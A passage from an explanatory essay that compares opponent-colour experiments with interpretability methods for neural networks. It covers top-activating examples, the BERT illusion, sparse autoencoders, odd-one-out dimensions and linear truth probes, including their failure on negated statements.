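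Those objections don't explain why the English speakers agreed. They had no training either, and they strongly preferred yellow to brown, though both should satisfy the instruction under Hering's theory. Conway and colleagues point out that children's books present yellow, but not brown, as a primary colour. The result is good evidence that easy agreement on "neither red nor green" is not universal, and weaker evidence that the equilibrium planes differ between cultures. Repeating the 1974 procedure, including the practice, with Tsimane' observers would directly test whether the planes differ.

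Lindsey and colleagues (2020) had obtained a result more favourable to Hering. They asked Somali and English speakers for yellow samples containing no red or green, and the two groups behaved similarly. Conway and colleagues reply that the instruction already named yellow, *jaale* in Somali, so participants were given the answer that Conway and colleagues' own test left open. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the hue elements in randomly chosen colours, the groups differed, but Conway and colleagues don't treat this as evidence against Hering, because *jaale* and "yellow" may not mean the same thing.

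### The wider dispute over Hering's theory

Conway and colleagues also reviewed evidence that doesn't depend on cancellation. People are no more consistent in choosing unique hues than in choosing the hues between them. Infants' colour categories don't match the four unique hues, and include purple. In philosophy, Arstila concludes that none of the reasons for dividing hues into unique and mixed ones justifies the division, though the division seems intuitive. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* finds that the hues of afterimages are not those that Hering's opponent pairs predict.

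On the other side, *A neural signature of the unique hues* (Forder, Bosten and colleagues, 2017) reports a small difference in brain activity. In electrical responses recorded from the scalp, one component, about 230 milliseconds after the colour appeared, peaked earlier for unique hues than for the hues between them. Forder and colleagues attribute this component to processing that comes after perception, and leave open how much innate wiring, language and surroundings each contribute to the difference. Conway and colleagues think colour-naming habits could be enough to produce it.

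## Reading a network's features through chosen inputs

Hue cancellation gives an experimenter only the final answer of a person or a network. With an artificial network, a researcher can also read each unit's response directly, so the network's axes are not hidden. But a response is only a number, and the researcher still has to choose inputs to find out which ones make it large, much as Jameson and Hurvich chose lights.

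### Naming a feature from its strongest examples

Researchers usually run a collection of images or texts through the network, rank them by one unit's response, and look for something the highest-ranked examples have in common. If the top ten images all show dogs, they label the unit a "dog" unit. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this method and its main alternative, generating an artificial input to maximize the unit's response.

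Write φ(x) for the activation vector that a layer holds for input x, and v for a direction. The top example is

x′ = the x in I that makes v·φ(x) largest,

where I is the set of test inputs. For a single unit, v has a 1 in that unit's place and 0 everywhere else. The result depends on I as well as on v, so it can change while the network stays the same.

The red-green direction from the earlier numerical example, 0.929X − 0.900Y − 0.030Z, illustrates this. If I is the whole spectrum in steps of 5 nm, at equal energy, the ten strongest responses all fall between 590 and 635 nm, and anyone who looked at those lights would name the direction "orange". If I contains only wavelengths below 500 nm, the top ten fall between 420 and 465 nm, and the name would be "violet". From either list alone, a viewer wouldn't arrive at "reddish", which covers both, or learn that green lights make the response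 negative.

The procedure produced many plausible names. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) matched single units of a scene classifier to many kinds of object that nobody had trained the network to label. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites such units as one reason to treat features as directions, but notes that the evidence for them had met with some scepticism.

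### Random directions and the BERT study

Some of that scepticism goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ranked images the network had not seen in training by how strongly they activated single units, and then random mixtures of units. With handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random mixture shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with photographs in AlexNet, a larger network. They concluded that single units are no better than random mixtures for this kind of inspection.

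Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no ratings, so their result was more a demonstration than a measurement. The result also counts against the method as much as against the units, because a test that random directions pass can't show whether a unit is special. They noted that such an analysis describes a network on one subset of inputs and does not explain its behaviour on the rest.

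In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured the problem in an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers from its last layer for each one. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 differed between collections. In the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have named the neuron confidently, but the name would have depended on the collection.

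Two annotators then examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, in 82% of those that most activated a random direction, and in 14% of sets drawn at random. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they weren't specific to neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

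Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. Similarly, for almost any weighting of the L, M and S cone responses, the spectral lights that score highest form one or two blocks of adjacent wavelengths, and each block looks like a colour we could name.

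The annotators also contributed to the illusion, as one found about three times as many patterns per direction as another. The illusion persisted without the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others, even though these made up 48% of the top-ten places.

Some directions in BERT did keep the same meaning across collections of text, but a pattern found in one collection usually did not hold in all four. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's response and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, depending on the collection, but only 1.9% held in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ordering would pass in even one collection only 1.7% of the time.

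Both studies are old for this field. Researchers have since moved from naming single units to naming learned directions, and have changed how they choose and check examples.

### Colour tuning in image networks

Top examples also fail to show what lowers a unit's response. This matters for colour because an opponent unit's response must rise for some hues and fall for others. In 2018, Rafegas and Vanrell looked for the image patches that most excited each unit and called a unit double opponent if it favoured two roughly opposite hues. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, object that such a unit may respond to both colours without distinguishing between them.

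They instead measured each unit's response to 360 fully saturated colours of medium lightness, one for each degree of the hue circle, and compared it with the unit's response to a black image. They classed a unit as colour-opponent if at least one hue raised its response above that baseline and at least one lowered it below. They applied this rule to small image classifiers whose second layer had between 1 and 32 channels. When that layer was very narrow, nearly all its units were opponent, and the next layer had fewer opponent units.

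Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of red, green and blue plus a constant. Its response to black is the constant. Because the hues include pure red, pure green and pure blue, the rule classes the unit as opponent exactly when it has both positive and negative weights. Hue cancellation can't distinguish an identity network with RGB input from one whose input is an opponent code with two colour channels, but the rule can. It correctly gives no opponent units for the first network and two for the second.

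However, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose we replace black with mid-grey. Each of the three colour values averages half its maximum over the hue circle, so the average of all 360 hues is mid-grey. A weighted sum that responds differently to different hues must therefore respond more strongly to some hues than to grey, and less strongly to others, just as a linear function that is zero at white must take both signs. Every unit in the RGB identity network would then count as opponent. The red unit, for example, gives 1 for red, 0.5 for grey and 0 for green.

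Saturation also affects whether a unit is classed as opponent. Take a unit with weights of 1 for red, −0.2 for green and 0 for blue. A vivid green (0, 1, 0) lowers its response to 0.2 below its baseline, the response to black, so the unit is opponent. A pale green (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) raises the response to 0.28 above the baseline. All other equally pale hues also raise it above the baseline, so the same unit is non-opponent when tested with pale colours. Harris and colleagues allow no tolerance, so even a tiny dip below the baseline counts.

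The black baseline causes a less obvious problem. The networks set negative responses to zero, and Harris and colleagues appear to classify units by their output after this step. A unit that gives zero for black can't go any lower, so it can't count as opponent whatever its weights. Harris and colleagues found no opponent units in freshly initialised networks and took this as evidence that training produces them. But if the constants in those networks also started at zero, as they often do, every unit would give zero for black and none could have counted as opponent.

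Other controls avoid this problem because they compare trained networks using the same test colours and baseline. When Harris and colleagues randomly shuffled the colour channels of each training image, most of the colour-opponent units disappeared, but units that compared different parts of the image remained. When they rotated all training colours by 90 degrees around the hue circle, a group of units preferred green instead of orange-red. The test colours and baseline affect how many units count as opponent, but they can't explain these changes, because only the training images differed.

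### Sparse autoencoders and the text behind them

Single units may be the wrong objects to name. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network uses more features than it has units, so the features overlap and each unit takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features as directions. For each activation vector h, it computes a long list of feature strengths z and then rebuilds h from them:

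z = σ(Aₑh + bₑ),  ĥ = A_d z + b_d,

where σ is a simple non-linear function and each column of A_d is one learned direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives the quantity that training makes small as

|h − ĥ|² + λS(z).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers usually train autoencoders on activations from a large body of text, so they have already chosen inputs before they look at any top examples.

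The choice of training inputs can affect which directions the autoencoder learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training activations, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "French" and "contract". In the training text, all French passages are contracts and all contracts are French, with both features at strength 1. If the penalty S adds up the strengths, using the two directions gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One direction halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore does better with a single "French contract" feature. It needs the separate directions only if the text also includes French novels and English contracts.

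The number of features also depends partly on the method. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling* reports that autoencoders trained on points around a circle can lower their loss slightly by covering the circle with more and more narrow features. If a network stored hue as a circle, a larger autoencoder could return more "hues" even though the network's representation of hue was the same.

The effect of the training text is hard to measure because the features differ even when the text is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and changed only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. A comparison of two training texts has to show a larger difference than the starting weights alone produce. *FaithfulSAE*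 (2025), which aims to remove the dependence on external datasets, also lists low reproducibility as a problem with sparse autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The others have little individual effect, and many respond to rare surface forms in the text. These unstable features still lie in roughly the same low-dimensional parts of activation space, so different runs often find the same space but with different axes. Colour matching left the same ambiguity in the cone sensitivities.

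In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers trained on autoencoder features also often generalised worse than ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations when the inputs changed. The changes included switching the language and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

### Automated descriptions in 2026

Nobody can read the top examples of 131,000 features, so language models now write most descriptions. They still rely partly on top examples. For instance, the filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a model to treat the most strongly activating words as the primary evidence.

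Other recent procedures address the weaknesses that the BERT study exposed. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model sees up to ten of a feature's top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range, then describes the feature in one sentence. A different model receives only that sentence and new excerpts, and has to predict where the feature is active. The new excerpts come from separate articles and include cases where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active, so a vague description such as "legal language" should lead to poor predictions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the test model has to predict which part of the activation range each document comes from, not just whether the feature is active.

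For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares kinds of evidence by testing how well a model predicts which of two images activates a feature more. The model is given only the images that activate the feature most, or also those that activate it least, or versions of the top images rebuilt with the feature turned up and down. Including these contrasting images is like showing someone greens as well as oranges.

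*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data used for these tests, which can let a scorer do well without reading the description. For example, if the active excerpts were longer than the inactive ones, a scorer could sort them by length alone. A high score would then be weak evidence that the description is accurate, even when the test uses new text.

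Researchers can correctly describe what activates a feature without knowing its function. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats each description as a hypothesis and separates claims that are easy to confuse. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, allow a researcher to steer the sentiment of the output, or carry the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs a different test.

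Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, replace the list of features with a written description. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into the description, and another copy turns the description back into a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can single out an activation without explaining it. Successful reconstruction shows that the text preserved information, but the identity network also preserves all its information, and we learned nothing about opponent channels from that.

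### Object concepts from odd-one-out choices

The owners of many large models do not give outsiders access to activations, so researchers have to work from behaviour, as Jameson and Hurvich did. In an odd-one-out task, a person or a model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. A fitting procedure then gives each object a list of numbers y that predicts the choices. The probability that objects i and j stay together when k is the third object is

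exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) / [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)].

Each position in the list is called a "dimension". Researchers name each dimension based on the objects with the highest numbers in that position, so the last step uses the top-example method again.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; journal version 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million choices from each of two models. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures. Fitting dimensions to these choices produced ones that people could easily name, such as "animal-related" and "food-related". The fitted dimensions predicted 56.7% of new choices by GPT-3.5 and 63.4% of those by Gemini. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the models' own inconsistency limited any prediction to about 65% and 74% respectively. The dimensions therefore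 summarise the choices well, but this does not show whether they correspond to anything inside the models.

The 1,854 objects in the study are all concrete things, so no dimension for something such as tense or politeness could appear. The size and variety of the set probably also affect the number of dimensions. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o judged 32 materials, and six dimensions accounted for all its choices, although the fitting method also differed. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions to match an earlier study of people, after finding that predictions stopped improving at about 60.

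The constraints on the fit matter even more, because the choices alone can't determine the axes. The formula uses only dot products, which don't change when all the lists are rotated together. To settle the axes, the procedure requires every number to be zero or positive and favors lists with many zeros. These constraints are reasonable and make the dimensions easier to name, but the researchers imposed them.

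Because the fit doesn't allow negative numbers, it also cannot report an opponent code. Suppose a model has a single signal that is +1 for animals and −1 for tools. The dot product is 1 for two objects of the same kind and −1 for a mixed pair. A second model has separate "animal" and "tool" signals, so animals are (√2, 0) and tools are (0, √2), and the dot products are 2 and 0. Each is exactly 1 higher than in the first model. That constant cancels out of the formula for choice probabilities, so the two models make the same choices with the same probabilities, and the fit must report two separate dimensions for both. It would therefore hide an opponent unit in a model that had one. Matching to grey led to the opposite error, producing opponent curves from networks without opponent units.

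Du and colleagues measured the similarities among 48 objects in two open models, once from the models' choices and once from their activations. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices also matched human similarities much more closely than its activations did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. Part of the gap between choices and activations may arise because the study compared activations by the cosine of the angle between vectors, a measure the model itself may not use. Even so, inferring the geometry of Qwen2-VL's activations from its choices would have given a largely wrong result.

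In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024; journal version 2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this gap by calculating the network's choices from its activations. They took the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and compared the activations for 20 million sets of three images using dot products. The two images with the highest dot product counted as the most similar pair, and the third as the network's odd one out. The fit gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. A linear readout from the layer explained over 75% of the variance in each of the network's dimensions, so the layer contains that information. But a linear readout can recover dimensions that aren't the layer's axes, as it can recover L − M from the cone responses.

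Their comparison with people again shows how much a dimension's top examples can leave out. One dimension from people and one from the network both looked like "animal". But when the researchers searched for images on which the two differed, they found animals that scored very low on the network's dimension, and cages and mesh that scored high. Images generated to maximise the network's dimensions had fitted the dimensions' names, so they did not reveal this mismatch. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network also made the same choice based on very different dimensions.

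Newer models agree with people more closely. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the similarity of pairs, and the structure of their ratings closely, though not perfectly, matched that of human ratings. But different internal codes can still produce this agreement in behaviour.

### Anderson's argument from 1978

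The psychologist John Anderson (1978) put that problem in general form during a dispute about mental images. One side held that people store what they see in a picture-like form, and the other that they store it as abstract propositions, the same form they use for language. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson argued that nobody can evaluate a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that use it. As an example, he defended a deliberately crude picture theory, with arrays of coloured dots linked to strings of words, and argued that the usual objections did not refute even that.

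The core of the argument is the same as in the invertible matrix example for a network's layers. If a rival theory recodes the internal state in any one-to-one way, and the process then undoes the recoding, the theory still predicts the same response to every stimulus. The animal and tool signals above are another example.

Anderson held that nobody could establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional without decisive physiological data. But he did not conclude that all theories are equally good. He thought simplicity and efficiency might help decide, for example, whether people have one code or separate codes for words and pictures.

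Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions he drew from it. One of the five fallacies Hayes-Roth alleged was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This is a fair objection to the broadest version of Anderson's argument. If one theory discards a distinction that the other keeps, no such function exists, and the right stimuli can tell the theories apart, just as two lights with different cone responses identified the network that kept only L + M and S. Anderson's argument holds for theories that keep the same distinctions, as the rival theories of opponent axes do.

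Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, which gives them the equivalent of Anderson's "physiological data". These recordings would immediately show whether a model has one signal for both animals and tools or a separate signal for each, if researchers knew which units or directions to examine and had tested them on more than the inputs that activate them most strongly.

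## Reading a network's features with linear probes

Researchers can also find a direction to examine by choosing a property in advance, rather than by ranking inputs by how strongly they activate a unit. They label examples that have the property and examples that lack it, then fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that separates the two groups. Much of this work looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of building a lie detector for language models.

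### Fitting a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical procedure. They give a language model labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record one layer's activation vector h at the final full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards through a text, so the last position is the one that can draw on the whole sentence. They subtract the average vector μ and compute

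p = σ(w·(h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Poulis and colleagues call w the layer's "truth direction".

In Llama-3.1-8B, h and w each have 4,096 entries, but the training set for simple facts has only 1,116 statements. With that many weights, a probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones, so it must be judged on statements it wasn't trained on. The researchers measure this performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

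A high AUROC shows that a weighted sum of this layer's activations separates true from false statements of the kind tested. As with L − M and the retina, it doesn't show that any unit encodes whether a statement is true. Brain researchers have the same difficulty when they decode, or predict, a stimulus or task from recorded activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that decoding reveals information that later neurons might use, but warn that a decoding model is not in general a model of how the brain processes information.

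Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the gap with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast prices very well by reversing his uncle's advice. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle neither believes them nor trades on them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's proposal that a pattern of activity represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first condition.

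### Recoding the activations

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The cosine depends on the coordinates used for the network's activations, so two probes can be perpendicular even if the features they pick out are related.

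Suppose one network holds x at some layer and an equivalent second network holds Ax, with its later weights compensating. A probe w on the first network corresponds to w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw on the second, where the superscript T means swapping rows and columns. The matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ is called the inverse transpose of A. The two probes give the same reading, because

w′·(Ax) = wᵀA⁻¹Ax = w·x.

For example, let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₂), where x₁ measures how French a text is and x₂ how formal it is. On the first network, the two probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. On the second, they are (1, −1) and (0, 1). A text with x = (3, 2) has activations (5, 2) in the second network, and the new probes still give 5 − 2 = 3 for French and 2 for formal. But the cosine between these probes is −1/√2, or about −0.71, so two unrelated features look opposed.

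We can also change a feature instead of measuring it. In the first network, adding (1, 0) makes a text more French and adding (0, 1) makes it more formal. In the second network, the same changes require adding (1, 0) and (1, 1), because a vector v that we add to x becomes Av. These two vectors have a cosine of +0.71, so the features look similar in the second network when we compare the vectors that change them, even though they look opposed when we compare their probes.

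In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that researchers routinely treat the two kinds of vector as interchangeable because software stores both as lists of the same length. They prove that no conversion between the two works in every coordinate system. To convert one into the other, a researcher must first choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

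Fitting a new probe to the recoded activations may not give w′, because researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, as Poulis and colleagues do. If a recoding shrinks one coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the probe needs a weight a hundred times larger to compensate, which the penalty discourages. Yao and colleagues note that the penalised fit is safe only under recodings that preserve all distances, such as rotations.

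A real language model has more or less of this freedom depending on where the researcher reads it. In the attention mechanism, each token (a word or part of one) has a query vector and a key vector, which affect the model's output only through the dot products between queries and keys. We can multiply all the keys by an invertible matrix and all the queries by its inverse transpose without changing those products. Many models also rotate these vectors to encode word order, which restricts the choice of matrix but still doesn't fix the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues give a practical example in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them, and so could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

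Truth probes usually read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Recoding the queries and keys doesn't affect this vector. Llama models also divide the vector by its overall size before each layer uses it, so later weights could compensate for a rotation but generally not for a matrix like A. The two-feature example is therefore a reason to ask for evidence that an angle means something, but it doesn't prove that every angle in the residual stream is arbitrary.

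Another fair objection is that training produces one particular network, and the angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they want researchers to check that an angle recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The existence of a linear readout depends less on the particular training run. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same output probabilities.

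### Choosing an inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes choosing the inner product based on meaning. The last step of a language model uses a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word that could come next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it can't determine the angles between them.

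Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. They require the directions for separable concepts to be perpendicular. They also assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language tells us nothing about its gender. This leads them to the inner product

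⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their entries vary together. Recoding the words by A turns C into ACAᵀ, and every A then cancels out of the formula.

We can check this with the earlier matrix. Suppose two concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) among the word vectors, and C is the identity matrix. After recoding, the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so their ordinary dot product is 1. C becomes [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], and the inner product that uses this inverse is still 0.

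The formula removes the dependence on coordinates, but it still involves choices. C is calculated by giving every word in the vocabulary equal weight, and weighting words by how often people use them would generally give a different C. Requiring concepts to be perpendicular also leaves as many free numbers as the vectors have dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for picking a unique value.

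They tested the result on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and many of the exceptions made sense, such as those between related verb forms or language pairs. A direction they computed only from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while a male-female direction did not.

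*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the reported perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. High dimension alone explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so nearly all such pairs are close to perpendicular. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately, and cosines far from zero are more informative.

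Ordinary angles may still have some meaning in trained networks. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour nearly perpendicular directions for independent concepts even though the training objective doesn't require them. Park and colleagues did not study the intermediate layers, where most truth probes are fitted.

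### Weights and patterns

Even when nobody disputes the coordinates, a large weight doesn't mean that a unit carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two recording channels:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d.

Suppose two channels record x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the brain signal of interest and d is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The best readout is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so both channels look equally important, even though x₂ contains none of the signal and is used only to subtract the disturbance. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

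In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel a misleading weight twice as large as the informative channel's. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the uninformative channel alone has 0.04. Combining them raises the correlation to 0.92, because the two channels share noise that the classifier can cancel.

To find where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into a pattern,

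a = Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. For a single probe, each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the probe's output. In the heartbeat example, let s and d be uncorrelated with variances 1 and 9. Then Σ = [[10, 9], [9, 9]] and the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in x₁ alone. Weights and pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and vary equally, but Haufe and colleagues say that real brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

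Recoding the channels by A turns the pattern a into Aa. A vector added to the activations changes in the same way, but a probe does not. The pattern is therefore a better starting point than the probe for learning what an activation looks like when the feature is present.

The pattern still depends on the inputs. If the heart beats harder whenever the signal is present, s and d might have a covariance of 2. The best weights would still be (1, −1), but the pattern would be (3, 2), which places part of the signal in x₂. Park and colleagues note a similar problem in text, where a probe for French could learn to use gender if French texts were disproportionately about men.

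### Truth and negation

Truth probes provide a well-studied case of such a coincidence, in which the sentences used for training contain no "not". Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, after we subtract the average, the activations are

h = τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

The direction t_G carries truth in general. The direction t_P carries the product of truth and polarity, where polarity means whether the statement is affirmative or negated. For affirmative statements the formula gives h = τ(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones h = τ(t_G − t_P). Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A probe trained on affirmative statements then points along (1, 2) and gives these scores:

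| Statement | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets every negated statement wrong because (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 1 − 4 = −3, which is negative. If t_P were shorter than t_G, the product would be positive, and a probe trained the same way would also classify negated statements correctly.

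In these sentences, τp is 1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it isn't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". An affirmative sentence is true exactly when the city is in the country, so training only on affirmative sentences can't separate τp from truth.

The weights (1, 0) also separate the affirmative training statements perfectly, and they work on the negated ones too. The penalty on large weights leads the fit to (1, 2) because that direction gives the widest separation for its length. The failure therefore depends partly on how the coordinates are scaled. If we shrink the second coordinate to a quarter of its size, true affirmative statements are at (1, 0.5) and true negated ones at (1, −0.5). A probe along (1, 0.5) then scores true negations at 0.75 and classifies every statement correctly, although the activations carry the same information as before.

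Real probes fail in much this way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b using affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts, a topic left out of training. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41%, well below chance, on negated versions of the same facts. When they added the affirmative facts and some labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. These probes were small non-linear networks, so the problem isn't limited to weighted sums.

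A probe could find a property other than truth, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". More varied training sentences would rule out some of these. But researchers can only train on statements whose truth they can label with confidence, and most of those are commonly believed.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs of a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to assign them probabilities that add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. In the two-direction formula, the activations of such a pair add up to 2τ·t_P, so a consistent probe must ignore t_P and should find t_G. But a probe can also satisfy both conditions by detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by standardising the affirmative and negated activations separately. Levinstein and Herrmann did the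 same, but got accuracies of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, whether or not they were true.

### Two truth directions or one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed the formula with t_G and t_P in *Truth is Universal* (2024) to explain the failure on negations. They found the same two-dimensional arrangement in several models from the Llama and Gemma families. Their classifier needs labels for both truth and polarity. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), it fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, projects each activation vector onto both, and combines the two numbers into a probability.

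Bürger and colleagues trained this classifier on simple statements, but it also did well in 52 more realistic scenarios in which the model itself produced the lies. A summary of *Truth is Universal* gives the classifier's accuracy as 95%, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS. Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8% in their conference slides.

The algebra alone gives little reason to believe that the network has a general truth signal. Take any two directions, u for truth in affirmative statements and v for truth in negated ones. We can always write them as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P by setting

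t_G = (u + v)/2,  t_P = (u − v)/2.

A network with entirely separate codes for the two kinds of statement would therefore also fit the formula. This is another change of basis, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on which basis the network uses. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features. The team conceded that they couldn't rule this out, but pointed to t_G's success with new topics, new types of statement and the realistic lies. That success is better evidence against a combination than the formula is, because separate codes for simple sentences wouldn't necessarily extend to such different cases.

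Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated sentences. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio in the numerical example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the shares were about equal. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated sentences.

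Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional arrangement is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property. They suggest that early probes pick up surface features such as polarity. But polarity alone would give an AUROC of 0.5 on both affirmative and negated sentences, since every sentence in a set has the same polarity. An AUROC near 0 on negations fits better with early probes picking up whether the city and the country belong together, before the model has combined that information with the "not".

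### How far truth probes generalise

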